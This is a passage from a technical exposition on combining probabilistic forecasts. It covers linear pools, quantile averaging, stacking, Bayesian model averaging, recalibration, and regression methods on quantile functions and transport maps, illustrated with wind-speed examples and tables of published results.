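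In the running example, the quantile average has the lower CRPS for outcomes between about 8.8 and 12.2, and the linear pool has the lower CRPS for all other outcomes. A forecaster who fears that all the components could be wrong in the same direction should therefore favour the linear pool, but one with enough past cases can compare the two methods on those cases.

### Angular combining and barycenters

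The choice need not be all or nothing. On a plot of the CDFs, the linear pool averages vertically, at a fixed value x, and the quantile average averages horizontally, at a fixed level p. Taylor and Meng propose averaging along a sloping line:

1. Draw a straight line that falls from left to right. It crosses each component CDF exactly once.
2. Average the coordinates of the crossing points. The result is one point on the combined CDF.
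3. Slide the line sideways and repeat until the points trace the whole curve.

The line through A's median, (8, 0.50), with a slope of −0.1 per metre per second crosses B's CDF at about (10.59, 0.24). The midpoint between these two points is (9.30, 0.37), so the combined CDF at 9.30 metres per second is 0.37. At the same wind speed, the CDF is 0.50 for the linear pool and 0.32 for the quantile average.

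The angle of the line is one extra parameter, which the forecaster can choose by trying every whole number of degrees from 0 to 90 and keeping the one with the best score on past cases. The angle is meaningful only if the axes have a common scale, so Taylor and Meng first rescale the horizontal axis to unit length. They prove that the angle has no effect on the mean and that every angular combination has a lower variance than the linear pool. If the components also share a symmetric, single-peaked shape and a common scale, the variance rises steadily with the angle. The forecaster can therefore use the weights to correct the centre and then the angle to correct the spread, provided that the correct spread lies between those of the two ordinary averages. The CRPS guarantee holds at every angle. In their study of Covid-19 deaths, the fitted angle improved on the linear pool by under 1% on average.

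These combinations can also be described as barycenters. A barycenter is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the components, so it depends on the choice of distance. With the squared Wasserstein distance, the problem can be solved separately at each probability level p. The number q that minimizes Σ wᵢ(q − Qᵢ(p))² is the weighted average of the component quantiles, so the Wasserstein barycenter of forecasts for a single quantity is the quantile average. If the squared distance is instead the integrated squared difference between CDFs, the same argument gives the linear pool. Taylor and Meng show that angular combinations are barycenters too.

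### Stacking

Stacking replaces equal weights with weights that would have worked well in the past. For a linear pool, the steps are:

1. Collect past cases, each with its outcome and with component forecasts that did not use that outcome.
2. Choose a proper score.
3. For any candidate weights, compute the pool in every case and average its scores.
4. Find the non-negative weights, summing to one, with the lowest average score.
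5. Apply those weights to the component forecasts for the next case.

Step 3 scores the pool as a whole rather than each component separately, so a mediocre component can receive a large weight if it does well where the others fail. Two nearly identical components may split the weight that one would have received alone.

Wu and Griffin trace log-score weights to a 2007 proposal by Hall and Mitchell. With enough data, these weights minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the pool from the true distribution, which is the pool's expected log score minus that of the true distribution. The method does not assume that any component is correct.

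CRPS weights have a simpler structure. For two components, let d be the average amount by which B's CRPS is lower than A's, and let D be the average of ∫(F_A(x) − F_B(x))² dx. The best weight on B is then

w = ½ + d/(2D)

cut off at 0 and 1. Equally good components get equal weights. A worse component keeps some weight until the gap in performance exceeds D, the measure of disagreement. In the single case with an outcome of 11, d is 1.77 and D is 2.37, so the best weight on B is 0.87. The pool then scores 0.63, slightly better than B alone, although the equally weighted pool lost to B. That weight has the benefit of hindsight. A real application estimates the weights on many past cases, and on new cases the estimation error can cost more than the weighting gains.

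With more components there is no such short formula, but the average CRPS is still a quadratic function of the weights. In *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings*, Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2024) prove this for a broad class of scores. They represent each distribution by its kernel embedding, which is a point in a space of functions. The score is half the squared distance between the forecast's point and the outcome's point. A linear pool's point is the weighted average of its components' points, so this squared distance is quadratic in the weights.

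The result makes fitting fast. The computer goes through the training cases once and stores a vector and a matrix with one row and one column per component. Standard software then solves a convex quadratic programme, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. For forecasts issued as samples, the matrix entries are simple averages over pairs of draws. The result also covers forecasts of several quantities at once, through a multivariate version of the CRPS. It does not cover the log score, which is not in the class.

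Allen and colleagues use the same method to fit a more flexible combination, which gives each model's lowest draw one weight, its second lowest another, and so on. They tested it on wind forecasts for 82 Swiss weather stations from three models, with 11, 21 and 51 draws each. The raw forecasts were too high and too narrow, and the fitted weights corrected both faults by being largest for the lowest and highest draws. On the test year, the CRPS was 10–18% lower than with one fitted weight per model. When the researchers corrected each model's bias and spread before combining, the largest weights moved to the central draws, as one would expect if pooling calibrated forecasts makes the combined forecast too wide.

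Stacking can also set the weights of a quantile average. The CRPS is then no longer quadratic in the weights, but it is still convex, so any local minimum that a numerical search finds is also global, as Taylor and Meng point out.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging also produces a linear pool, but each model's weight is the probability that it is the true one, given the data. If the models start with equal probabilities, each weight is proportional to the product of the densities the model assigned to the past outcomes.

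Bayesian model averaging weights tend to concentrate on one model. If one model's log score is better than another's by 0.05 per case, the total gap after 200 cases is 10, and the first model's weight is about 22,000 times the second's. This is reasonable if one of the models generated the data. If none did, a mixture of the two may predict better than either, and stacking can find that mixture, while Bayesian model averaging gives the second model almost no weight.

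Wu and Griffin add that the weights respond slowly to change because they accumulate evidence over the whole sample. One remedy is to discount old evidence. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, an outcome from 50 periods ago counts about 8% as much as the latest one. A factor of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian model averaging.

### Recalibrating a pool

No choice of weights can make a linear pool narrower than its formula allows. Forecasters can instead correct the pool after computing it. The beta-transformed linear pool of Gneiting and Ranjan passes the pooled CDF through the CDF of a beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1:

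G(x) = B(w₁F₁(x) + … + wₖFₖ(x); α, β)

With α = β = 1, the beta CDF is a straight line and leaves the pool unchanged. With α = β = 1.5, pooled probabilities of 10% and 90% become 5.2% and 94.8%, so the distribution narrows. Values below 1 widen it, and unequal values shift it up or down. Forecasters fit α and β together with the weights, usually by optimizing the log score.

The spread-adjusted linear pool is simpler. It multiplies the width of every component by a common factor c, keeps each median in place, and then pools as usual. A factor below 1 offsets the width that pooling adds. The method cannot correct for components that are all badly biased in the same direction, because it does not move their medians.

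Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, describe a third option, the Gaussian pool. It converts each component's CDF value to a standard Normal quantile, averages those quantiles, subtracts a constant μ, divides by a constant σ, and converts the result back to a probability. With equal weights, μ = 0 and σ = 1, forecasts A and B combine into a Normal with mean 9.33 and standard deviation 1.33. The mean is closer to A's because A is sharper. Lowering σ narrows the combined forecast and changing μ shifts it, so these parameters are easier to interpret than α and β.

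Gneiting and Ranjan tested their corrections on two-day forecasts of the maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. The components were eight runs of a weather model, each turned into a Normal distribution after a bias correction. They fitted the combinations on 500 days and tested them on 559 later days. In the table, the typical standard deviation is in degrees Celsius, and a calibrated forecast would have a PIT variance of 0.083.

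| Forecast | Typical standard deviation | PIT variance | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single component, picked on the test set | 2.00 | 0.069 | 2.041 |
| Linear pool, fitted weights | 2.15 | 0.057 | 2.010 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 1.79 | 0.070 | 1.961 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 1.77 | 0.072 | 1.960 |
| Weights and component spread fitted together | 1.80 | 0.070 | 1.963 |

The plain pool beat every component, and recalibration then improved the forecasts more than pooling had. The method in the last row, which meteorologists also call Bayesian model averaging, estimates the weights and a common component spread in one step. Its components are 20–29% narrower than those fitted separately, so the excess width comes partly from fitting each component as if it would be used alone.

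Recalibration is not always worthwhile. On daily returns of the S&P 500 stock index, the corrected pools improved the log score by only 0.001 over the plain linear pool. Gneiting and Ranjan also suggest keeping the plain pool when training data are scarce.

### Corrections that change over time

A correction fitted once removes the average fault over the training period. If a pool is too wide in calm months and too narrow in stormy ones, the two faults cancel in the average, and the fitted correction does almost nothing. Wu and Griffin therefore update the correction after every outcome, moving the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the latest log score. They run five versions in parallel, from one that never changes to one that adapts quickly, and give more weight to those that have done well recently.

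Even frequent updates lag behind a sudden change because the correction adjusts only after several outcomes have arrived. Another version adds a small neural network that uses eight features of the current pool, such as its spread and skewness, to set part of the correction before the outcome is known. The correction is either a beta CDF or a more flexible spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces.

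In simulations where the spread of the component means switched between narrow and wide, updating the parameters improved the log score by 0.07 to 0.09 per period over a correction re-estimated on all past data. The network improved the score by another 0.02 to 0.03. Where the fault was constant, updating the parameters made the score about 0.02 worse, because they kept changing in response to noise. The spline was necessary when the PIT histogram had two or three peaks, because no beta CDF can remove that pattern.

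Wu and Griffin also show that the expected gain in log score from any such correction is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT distribution from a flat one. If a pool's PIT values follow a beta distribution with α = β = 1.5, which has a clear hump, this limit is 0.048 per case. The gain at Seattle was about that size. If the PIT histogram is flat, no correction of this kind can help, however poor the forecasts are in other respects.

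The results on real data fit this pattern. For monthly returns of nine currencies against the US dollar, the linear pool was close to calibrated, and no correction significantly improved its log score. Some corrections worsened it, in two cases by about 0.04 per month. Another combination method, Bayesian predictive synthesis, produced wider forecasts for the same currencies. Updated beta corrections significantly improved its log score for three of them, by up to 0.05 per month.

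For quarterly US inflation, the pool's forecasts tended to be too high, and all six corrections made the PIT histogram acceptably flat. The log score changed little. A fixed beta correction improved it by 0.032, and a fixed spline, which had 13 parameters estimated from at most 150 past outcomes, worsened it by 0.045. Neither change was statistically significant. The clearest benefit was in the 95% prediction intervals, where the updated beta correction lowered the interval score by about 9%.

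## Regression of quantile functions on quantile functions

When the observed outcome of each past case is a distribution, such as all the wind speeds recorded in a day, a single regression can both pool the forecasts and recalibrate the result. It estimates the weights, the shift and the spread by least squares. Pegoraro and Beraha fit such a regression to quantile functions. If the output for a new case is not a valid quantile function, they replace it with the nearest valid one.

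### Why quantile functions suit least squares

The squared Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest mean squared distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Suppose a forecast puts half its probability at 1 and half at 4, while the observed distribution has half at 2 and half at 6. Moving 1 to 2 and 4 to 6 gives a mean squared distance of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, while moving 1 to 6 and 4 to 2 gives (25 + 4)/2 = 14.5. The first way gives the smallest possible value, so the squared Wasserstein distance is 2.5.

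On the real line, the optimal transport plan preserves order, so it moves each quantile of one distribution to the same quantile of the other. The squared Wasserstein distance therefore equals the ordinary squared distance between the two quantile functions, and standard regression methods for curves apply to quantile functions without approximation. This does not hold for joint distributions of several quantities. Pegoraro and Beraha point out that the space of distributions is then curved and that the optimal plan has to be computed numerically.

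Even for distributions on the real line, not every curve is a quantile function, because quantile functions must be non-decreasing. Sums and positive multiples of non-decreasing functions are also non-decreasing, but differences may not be. A regression with unconstrained coefficients can subtract one quantile function from another, so the curve it produces may decrease somewhere.

### The model and its coefficients

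The regression equation is

Q(t) = α(t) + Σⱼ ∫ βⱼ(t, s) Qⱼ(s) ds

followed by monotone projection, which replaces the result by the nearest non-decreasing function. Here t is a probability level of the output and s is a probability level of an input, and the integral runs over s from 0 to 1. (Pegoraro and Beraha exchange the two letters in their equation for several components.) The intercept α is a curve, and each component has a coefficient surface βⱼ that links every input level to every output level.

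Suppose β for component A equals 2 at t = 0.9 and all s between 0.45 and 0.55. Raising A's quantiles by 1 metre per second over that band then raises the 90% quantile of the output by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 metres per second. To see what a component contributes to one output quantile, fix t and look at β as a function of s:

- If β is constant at 1, the integral is the component's mean, and the shape of the component has no effect.
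- If β is negative at low s and positive at high s, the output quantile rises when the component becomes wider.
- The integral of β over s is the effect of moving the whole component up by one unit. If these integrals add up to less than 1 across components, a shift that all components share moves the output by less than the full amount.

A constant surface is enough to turn a forecast of a day's average wind speed into a forecast of the speeds within the day. Suppose forecast A is Normal with mean 8 and standard deviation 1, β = 1, and α(t) = 2z(t), where z(t) is the standard Normal quantile. The output is then Normal with mean 8 and standard deviation 2. Its centre comes from A's mean, and its spread comes from the intercept, which represents the usual spread of speeds within a day.

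Fitted surfaces often look more informative than they are. If every forecast from a component is Normal, with mean m and standard deviation σ, the integral reduces to

b₀(t) × m + b₁(t) × σ

where b₀(t) is the integral of β(t, s) over s, and b₁(t) is the integral of β(t, s)z(s). Only these two curves affect the forecast. Infinitely many surfaces share them, and the penalty used in fitting determines which surface the software returns, so a peak at one pair of levels may have no meaning. Similar components cause the same difficulty, because adding something to one surface and subtracting it from the other hardly changes the output. The consistency proof by Pegoraro and Beraha also concerns predictions. It measures the error of a surface only through its effect on the forecasts. Their reading of the wind-speed surfaces, in which one component pushes the lower tail down and the upper tail up,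 therefore describes the fitted equation better than it describes the component.

The model also cannot account for the size of a disagreement between components independently of its direction. It is linear in their quantiles, so if it widens the forecast when B is 4 above A, it must narrow the forecast when B is 4 below A. A linear pool widens the forecast in both cases. A forecaster who expects disagreement to signal an unsettled day could add the absolute difference between the component medians as another predictor.

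### From curves to a finite calculation

To fit the model, Pegoraro and Beraha write every curve as a weighted sum of J quadratic B-splines, ψ₁ to ψ_J. These are smooth, overlapping bumps built from pieces of parabolas that join at equally spaced levels. Their examples mostly use 20 bumps, so 20 weights represent each quantile function.

A quadratic spline is non-decreasing exactly when its coefficients are, which makes validity easy to check. Its slope is linear between the joins, so it is non-negative everywhere if it is non-negative at the joins. At each join, the slope is proportional to the difference between two neighbouring coefficients. With 20 basis functions, 19 inequalities therefore replace a condition on infinitely many quantile levels. For cubic splines, non-decreasing coefficients still guarantee a non-decreasing curve, but some valid curves have coefficients that are out of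 order.

The procedure has six steps.

1. Approximate each quantile function by a spline. Case i then has a coefficient vector aᵢⱼ for each component j and a vector yᵢ for the observed distribution.
2. Compute the Gram matrix E, whose entries are the integrals of ψₖ(s)ψₗ(s) over s. The squared distance between two splines with coefficient vectors u and v is (u − v)ᵀE(u − v). A plain sum of squared differences would be wrong because neighbouring bumps overlap.
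3. Represent each surface βⱼ by a J × J matrix Θⱼ, using products of one bump in t and one in s. The integral in the model becomes the matrix product ΘⱼEaᵢⱼ.
4. Subtract the averages ȳ and āⱼ over the training cases. Choose the matrices that minimize the average squared distance between yᵢ − ȳ and Σⱼ ΘⱼE(aᵢⱼ − āⱼ), plus ρ times a penalty.
5. Set the intercept to ȳ − Σⱼ ΘⱼEāⱼ, so that average inputs produce the average observed distribution.
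6. For a new case, add the intercept to Σⱼ ΘⱼEaⱼ, and project the result onto the non-decreasing coefficient vectors.

The penalty grows with the size and slopes of the coefficient surfaces, so it favours small, smooth ones. A larger ρ strengthens this effect, and forecasters usually choose ρ by cross-validation. For any ρ, the fourth step has an exact solution in matrix form and needs no iterative search.

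The sixth step solves a small quadratic programme to find the vector w that minimizes (c − w)ᵀE(c − w) subject to w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ w_J, where c is the raw coefficient vector. The amount of computation grows at most with the cube of J, which is negligible for 20 bumps.

The number of bumps matters more for the surfaces than for the quantile functions, because the matrices have J² entries. Pegoraro and Beraha suggest the smallest J that reproduces the data accurately enough for the task. In one of their simulations, the true surface was the smooth function (t − ½)³ + (s − ½)³, and ten bumps would have been enough. When they replaced this surface with a 10 × 10 grid of flat steps, 20 bumps were too few, but 50 did about as well as 100.

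Their theory assumes quantile functions with bounded third derivatives. A Normal quantile function violates this assumption because it is unbounded near levels 0 and 1. Splines are finite at every level, and though they can still approximate a Normal quantile function closely in average squared distance, the outermost part of a fitted tail depends on the approximation as well as the data.

### Repairing an output that is out of order

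A version with only three levels shows how an invalid output arises. Suppose past data have produced the following equations, where A₅₀ is A's median, B₁₀ is B's 10% quantile, and so on:

- 10% quantile = −4.00 + 0.5 × A₅₀ + 0.5 × B₅₀
- 50% quantile = −0.50 + 0.5 × A₅₀ + 0.5 × B₅₀
- 90% quantile = 1.66 + 0.5 × A₅₀ + 0.5 × B₅₀ − 0.5 × (B₉₀ − B₁₀)

The last term gives a negative weight to B's spread. If B's standard deviation were 1, the distance between its outer quantiles would be 2.56, and the output would be 6.0, 9.5 and 10.4, in increasing order. With B's actual standard deviation of 2, that distance is 5.12 and the raw output is 6.0, 9.5 and 9.1, so the 90% quantile lies below the median.

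Monotone projection finds the non-decreasing triple with the smallest squared distance from the raw output. With equal weights on the three levels, it replaces the two out-of-order values with their average and returns (6.0, 9.3, 9.3). If the median had a weight of 0.4 and the other two levels 0.3 each, the shared value would be 9.33. For longer lists, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm repeats this averaging until no value is lower than the one before it.

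Sorting is simpler and gives (6.0, 9.1, 9.5). The result can be interpreted as the distribution of the raw output at a randomly chosen probability level.

*Wasserstein Regression* (Chen, Lin and Müller, 2020) offers a third repair. Its regression for a single distributional predictor is essentially the same linear model in different coordinates, relating the response's deviation from the average response distribution to the predictor's deviation from its own average. Instead of a smoothness penalty, it uses a limited number of principal components, the main patterns in which the curves vary. If the predicted quantiles are out of order, the method multiplies the whole predicted deviation by a number below 1, small enough that they are in order, a step the paper calls boundary projection.

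In the three-level example, suppose the average past distribution has quantiles 7.5, 9.0 and 10.6. The raw output deviates from them by −1.5, 0.5 and −1.5. Multiplying these deviations by 0.8 is just enough to restore the order and gives (6.3, 9.4, 9.4). This also moves the 10% quantile from 6.0 to 6.3, although it was not out of order.

The table compares the repairs. Its last column shows the sum of squared errors if the day's observed quantiles are 6.2, 9.0 and 10.2.

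| Repair | Output | Squared distance from raw output | Squared error on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0, 9.5, 9.1 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Monotone projection | 6.0, 9.3, 9.3 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Sorting | 6.0, 9.1, 9.5 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Boundary projection | 6.3, 9.4, 9.4 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

Neither projection nor sorting can increase the squared distance to any valid quantile function. Boundary projection has no such guarantee, because it can move quantiles that were already accurate.

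Projection stays closest to the raw output, but not necessarily to the true quantiles. For two quantiles in the wrong order, sorting is more accurate than equally weighted projection whenever the true gap exceeds half the overlap. Here the overlap is 0.4 and the true gap is 1.2, so this condition is easily met. Sorting will usually be more accurate when the levels are few and far apart. On a fine grid, neighbouring true quantiles are close together, so averaging out the noise becomes more valuable than preserving the two values. Projection also creates flat stretches in the quantile function. In the example, the 50% and 90% quantiles are equal, so the forecast puts 40% of its probability on exactly 9.3 and has no density there.

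Pegoraro and Beraha object to sorting because the sorted curve can lie far from the raw one. However, the triangle inequality and the guarantee above imply that the sorted curve is at most twice as far from the raw curve as the projected curve is. In the example it is exactly twice as far, with squared distances of 0.32 for the sorted curve and 0.08 for the projected one.

Their objection to boundary projection is more serious. A single small violation shrinks the whole predicted deviation, including both tails. If the average distribution is nearly flat where the violation occurs, the multiplier can fall close to zero and remove almost all of that deviation. In one illustration, boundary projection shrinks the output towards a uniform distribution on [0, 1] and leaves no probability outside −17 to 17, while the raw output and its monotone projection both spread theirs between −45 and 45.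 Chen, Lin and Müller shrink towards the average response distribution, which should usually cut less from the tails.

All these repairs should become less important as data accumulate. If the linear model is correct, its true output is an average of valid quantile functions and therefore valid, so violations come from estimation error. In simulations by Chen, Lin and Müller, the fitted model seldom needed boundary projection with 200 cases, but it needed a repair more often with 20. They also tried a fourth remedy, which refits the model on a wider range of values and then cuts the forecast back to the original range. With 20 cases, it failed to restore the order in about 15–25% of the runs where the problem occurred. Frequent violations with several hundred cases are a reason to suspect that the relationship is not linear, or that new inputs lie outside the range of the training data.

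### The quantile average as a special case

Every quantile average is a special case of the regression. If the intercept is zero and Θⱼ is the weight wⱼ times the inverse of E, then ΘⱼEaⱼ = wⱼaⱼ, and the output is the weighted average of the component quantile functions. This average needs no projection if the weights are non-negative. The linear pool is not a special case, because it averages CDFs, and its quantiles are not linear functions of the component quantiles.

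The smoothness penalty discourages the special case of a quantile average. In that case, the output at level t depends only on the inputs at the same level, so the surface is a narrow ridge along the line t = s. With 20 bumps and a weight w of 0.25, the average height of the ridge is 5. The integral of its square is 20w², compared with w² for a constant surface of height w. The penalty on slopes also discourages the ridge's steep sides. With more bumps, the ridge becomes taller and narrower, and no surface whose square has a finite integral reproduces the quantile average for every possible input.

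For some components, a gentler surface gives the same result. If all forecasts are Normal, then β(t, s) = w(1 + z(t)z(s)) turns each input into exactly w times its own quantile function, and the integral of the squared surface is only 2w², although the surface is still steep near levels 0 and 1. The penalty therefore pulls the fit away from the quantile average less strongly when components differ only in location and scale than when their shapes vary in detail.

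As the penalty ρ grows, the surfaces shrink towards zero rather than towards equal weights. Only the intercept is left, which by then equals the average quantile function of the training cases, so the output describes an average day even if all components forecast a storm. Without an intercept, the forecast shrinks towards zero at every level, which is worse. If the penalty applied only to the surfaces' slopes, constant surfaces would remain, and the output would have the average past shape, shifted according to the component means.

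The quantile average becomes the fallback if the regression uses the components to predict the difference between each observed quantile function and the quantile average. At forecast time, the predicted difference is added to the new quantile average before projection. With a heavy penalty, the result is now the quantile average itself if there is no intercept, or the quantile average corrected for its average past error at each level if there is one.

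### Regressions that need no repair

Other methods restrict the coefficients so that every output is a valid quantile function. Some of the earliest came from symbolic data analysis, a field that treats histograms and intervals as single observations. The basic version predicts Q(t) as a constant plus Σⱼ cⱼQⱼ(t), with non-negative coefficients that need not sum to one. The prediction never decreases in t, but no component can have a negative effect, and the same coefficient applies to both a component's centre and its spread.

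Irpino and Verde separate these two roles. They split each quantile function into its mean mⱼ and the remainder Qⱼ(t) − mⱼ:

Q(t) = b₀ + Σⱼ bⱼmⱼ + Σⱼ cⱼ(Qⱼ(t) − mⱼ), with every cⱼ ≥ 0

The coefficients on the means can have either sign. With b₀ = −0.5, both bⱼ equal to 0.5 and both cⱼ equal to 0.4, forecasts A and B combine into a Normal distribution with mean 9.5 and standard deviation 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.2. This model can remove a shared bias and narrow the combined forecast with only two coefficients per component.

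Dias and Brito instead include each component twice, as Qⱼ(t) and as −Qⱼ(1 − t), the quantile function of the same distribution reflected around zero. The two terms have non-negative coefficients aⱼ and dⱼ. A Normal component contributes (aⱼ − dⱼ) times its mean to the output's mean and (aⱼ + dⱼ) times its standard deviation to the output's standard deviation. A component can therefore lower the forecast's centre while still widening the forecast. But because aⱼ + dⱼ is never smaller than aⱼ − dⱼ, a model with a single component cannot follow the component's centre one for one and also produce a narrower distribution.

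Both histogram models have a constant intercept. They can rescale and combine the input shapes, and the Dias and Brito model can also reflect them, but Normal components always produce a Normal output. The intercept in the functional model is a curve, α(t), so if wind speeds within a day are skewed, that model can produce a skewed output even from Normal components.

Transport-map regression, which Ghodrati and Panaretos introduced in 2022, can change the shape as well. It passes every quantile of the predictor through one increasing function T, so the output is Q(t) = T(Q₁(t)). If T(8) = 7, a forecast quantile of 8 becomes 7, whatever its probability level. The coefficient surfaces of the functional model are linear and act on probability levels, whereas T acts on wind speeds and can be nonlinear. For example, it could reduce only the forecasts above 15 metres per second. The output is always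 a valid quantile function because T keeps the quantiles in order. The original model takes only one predictor and has no intercept.

### Several transport maps with weights

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-transport Distributional Regression*, extend this approach to several components. Each component has its own map Tⱼ and its own weight wⱼ:

Q(t) = w₀T₀(Q₀(t)) + w₁T₁(Q₁(t)) + … + w_K T_K(Q_K(t))

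The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Q₀ is a fixed reference distribution that serves as an intercept. The choice of Q₀ does not affect the predictions, because T₀ can turn one reference into another. If every map leaves its input unchanged and w₀ is zero, the model reduces to the quantile average.

The fitting procedure starts close to that special case. It sets every map to the identity and chooses the weights by least squares, which amounts to stacking the component quantile functions together with the reference. It then updates each map in turn, holding the others fixed. Each update is a weighted isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function by least squares, much like the monotone projection above. After updating all the maps, it re-estimates the weights and repeats the cycle until the results stabilize.

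Multi-transport regression has different restrictions from the functional model. The median of the output depends only on the component medians, so a component's spread cannot affect the output's centre, and no component can have a negative effect. Unlike a linear model, the maps can correct biases that vary non-linearly with wind speed, such as one that appears only above 15 metres per second.

In simulations with one predictor, Chen, Li and colleagues generated data from their own model and varied how the true weight was split between the predictor and the reference. They compared three methods by root mean squared Wasserstein distance on new cases, with 200 training cases and 200 readings per distribution. The third method, geodesic regression, moves the average response distribution according to how far the predictor lies from its own average.

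| True weight on the predictor | Multi-transport | Single transport map | Geodesic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.103 |
| 0.5 | 0.073 | 0.125 | 0.082 |
| 0 | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.070 |

The middle column shows why an intercept matters. When the predictor is irrelevant, a single transport map must still use it to build the forecast, and the error triples. The advantage over geodesic regression is less informative because the data were generated from the multi-transport model. With two predictors, the errors were 0.074–0.076 for multi-transport regression and 0.080–0.103 for geodesic regression. The geodesic model also depends on the order in which its predictors enter.

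The same researchers then predicted the distribution of men's ages at death in 2010 for 34 countries, using the 2005 distributions for men and women. They left out one country at a time and fitted the models on the other 33. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.530 for multi-transport regression, 0.559 for geodesic regression and 0.618 for a single transport map applied to the men's distribution. The single map used less information, but they report that multi-transport regression was also clearly more accurate when it used only the men's distribution, thanks to the reference. They did not test the projected regression of Pegoraro and Beraha or a forecast of no change from 2005.

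The method is attractive partly because it gives each component a single weight. For Bulgaria, the weights were 0.83 for the men's 2005 distribution, 0.09 for the women's and 0.08 for the reference. The weights are less certain than the forecasts they produce. In one simulation, the first of two predictors had all the true weight. With 400 cases and 200 readings per distribution, the average error of the weight vector was still 0.098, while the prediction error was 0.008. A smaller weight with a steeper map can give nearly the same forecast. To separate weight from steepness, the model requires every map to keep both ends of the permitted range fixed, so the data determine the weights poorly if few observations lie near those ends.

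Flexible maps also need a lot of data. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that the prediction error shrinks at least as fast as one over the cube root of the number of cases, if each distribution has enough readings. At that rate, halving the error takes eight times as many cases.

### Regression on densities

The simplicial approach works with densities instead of quantile functions. It takes the logarithm of each density and subtracts that logarithm's average over the range of possible values. The transformed curves can be negative, so an ordinary functional regression can predict them. Exponentiating the output and rescaling it to have an area of 1 always gives a valid density.

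Averages also have a different meaning on the log-density scale. The equal-weight log-density average of forecasts A and B is Normal with mean 8.8 and standard deviation 1.26, while their quantile average has mean 10 and standard deviation 1.5. The log-density average lies closer to A because A is sharper. When two forecasts each have a sharp peak, their quantile average has one peak halfway between the two, while their log-density average puts its probability where both densities are still reasonably high.

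The main weakness of the simplicial approach is that all densities must be positive over the same range, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. One remedy is to add a tiny constant to every density. With a constant of 10⁻¹², the logarithm outside a distribution's range is about −28, whereas a density of 1 has a logarithm of 0. If two distributions end at slightly different points, their transformed curves differ hugely there, and that difference dominates the least-squares fit. The alternative is to keep only the range that all distributions share, which can discard most of the data.

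Pegoraro and Beraha compared this approach with their quantile-function regression in two simulations, each with 100 pairs of distributions. They predicted each response from a model fitted to the other 99 pairs and measured the error by Wasserstein distance. Both methods used 20 spline functions and a penalty chosen by grid search.

In the first simulation, the response quantile functions were linear transformations of the predictor quantile functions, built so that every response was valid. Quantile-function regression predicted better than the simplicial method. However, the distributions did not all cover the same range, so the simplicial method needed the added constant of 10⁻¹², and it is unclear how much of its extra error came from that constant and how much from fitting the wrong model. In the second simulation, the transformed log densities followed a linear model, and all distributions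 covered the interval from 0 to 1. The simplicial method predicted better there, but quantile-function regression still captured much of the relationship. This is useful evidence that quantile-function regression is robust, although the error was measured in Wasserstein distance, which that method minimizes. Neither simulation tested monotone projection on a relationship whose unprojected output was not monotone.

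Chen, Lin and Müller ran a similar comparison with another transformation, the logarithm of the slope of the quantile function, which also removes the constraint but distorts distances between distributions. Their Wasserstein regression was more accurate in all eight settings, which combined two pairs of average distributions with 20 or 200 cases and 50 or 500 readings per distribution. They too generated the data from their own model. The transformed method did especially badly when the average densities fell to zero at the edges of the range, where the slope of the quantile function becomes very large.

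| Method | Valid without repair | Can change the shape of the inputs | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional regression with monotone projection | No | Yes, through the intercept and links between levels | Linear, and needs a penalty |
| Histogram regression | Yes | Only by rescaling, reflecting and mixing them | Non-negative effects of spread |
| Single transport map | Yes | Yes, through the map | One component, no intercept |
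| Multi-transport regression | Yes | Yes, through the maps and the reference | No negative effects or links between levels |
| Simplicial regression | Yes | Yes, through the log densities | All densities must be positive over one range |

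## Regression when each case has one observed outcome

Most forecasters observe only one number per case, such as one electricity price per hour, so they have no observed quantile function to use as the response. They can instead fit a regression by minimizing pinball loss across many past cases.

### Quantile regression averaging

Quantile regression averaging (QRA) fits a separate linear equation at each probability level p:

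Q(p) = b₀(p) + b₁(p)Q₁(p) + … + bₖ(p)Qₖ(p)

The steps are:

1. Choose a level, say 90%.
2. For each past case, collect the outcome and the components' 90% quantiles.
3. For any candidate coefficients, compute the combined quantile in every case and its pinball loss against the outcome.
4. Find the coefficients with the lowest total loss.
5. Repeat for the other levels.
6. Apply the equations to the new component forecasts, and sort or project the results if they are out of order.

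Fitting the intercept to minimize average pinball loss makes the share of past outcomes below each combined quantile about equal to that quantile's level.

Suppose that forecasts A and B always have standard deviations of 1 and 2, as in the running example, while their means vary from day to day. The outcome is really Normal, with a mean 0.5 below the midpoint of the two component means and a standard deviation of 1.2. With enough past cases, QRA finds weights of 0.5 on each component at every level, and these intercepts:

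| Level | A | B | Average of A and B | Intercept | Combined quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.72 | 9.44 | 8.08 | −0.12 | 7.96 |
| 50% | 8.00 | 12.00 | 10.00 | −0.50 | 9.50 |
| 90% | 9.28 | 14.56 | 11.92 | −0.88 | 11.04 |

The intercepts lower the distribution by 0.5 and reduce the standard deviation from the quantile average's 1.5 to the correct 1.2. QRA therefore pools and recalibrates in one step. The outer quantile levels are harder to estimate because 500 past cases contain only about five outcomes below the true 1% quantile.

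### Point forecasts or distributions as inputs

The original version of QRA uses only point forecasts. Lipiecki and Weron (2025), in *PostForecasts.jl*, credit it to Nowotarski and Weron and write each quantile as an intercept plus a weighted sum of the point forecasts. Only the coefficients differ between quantile levels, so the spread of the combined forecast comes entirely from past errors.

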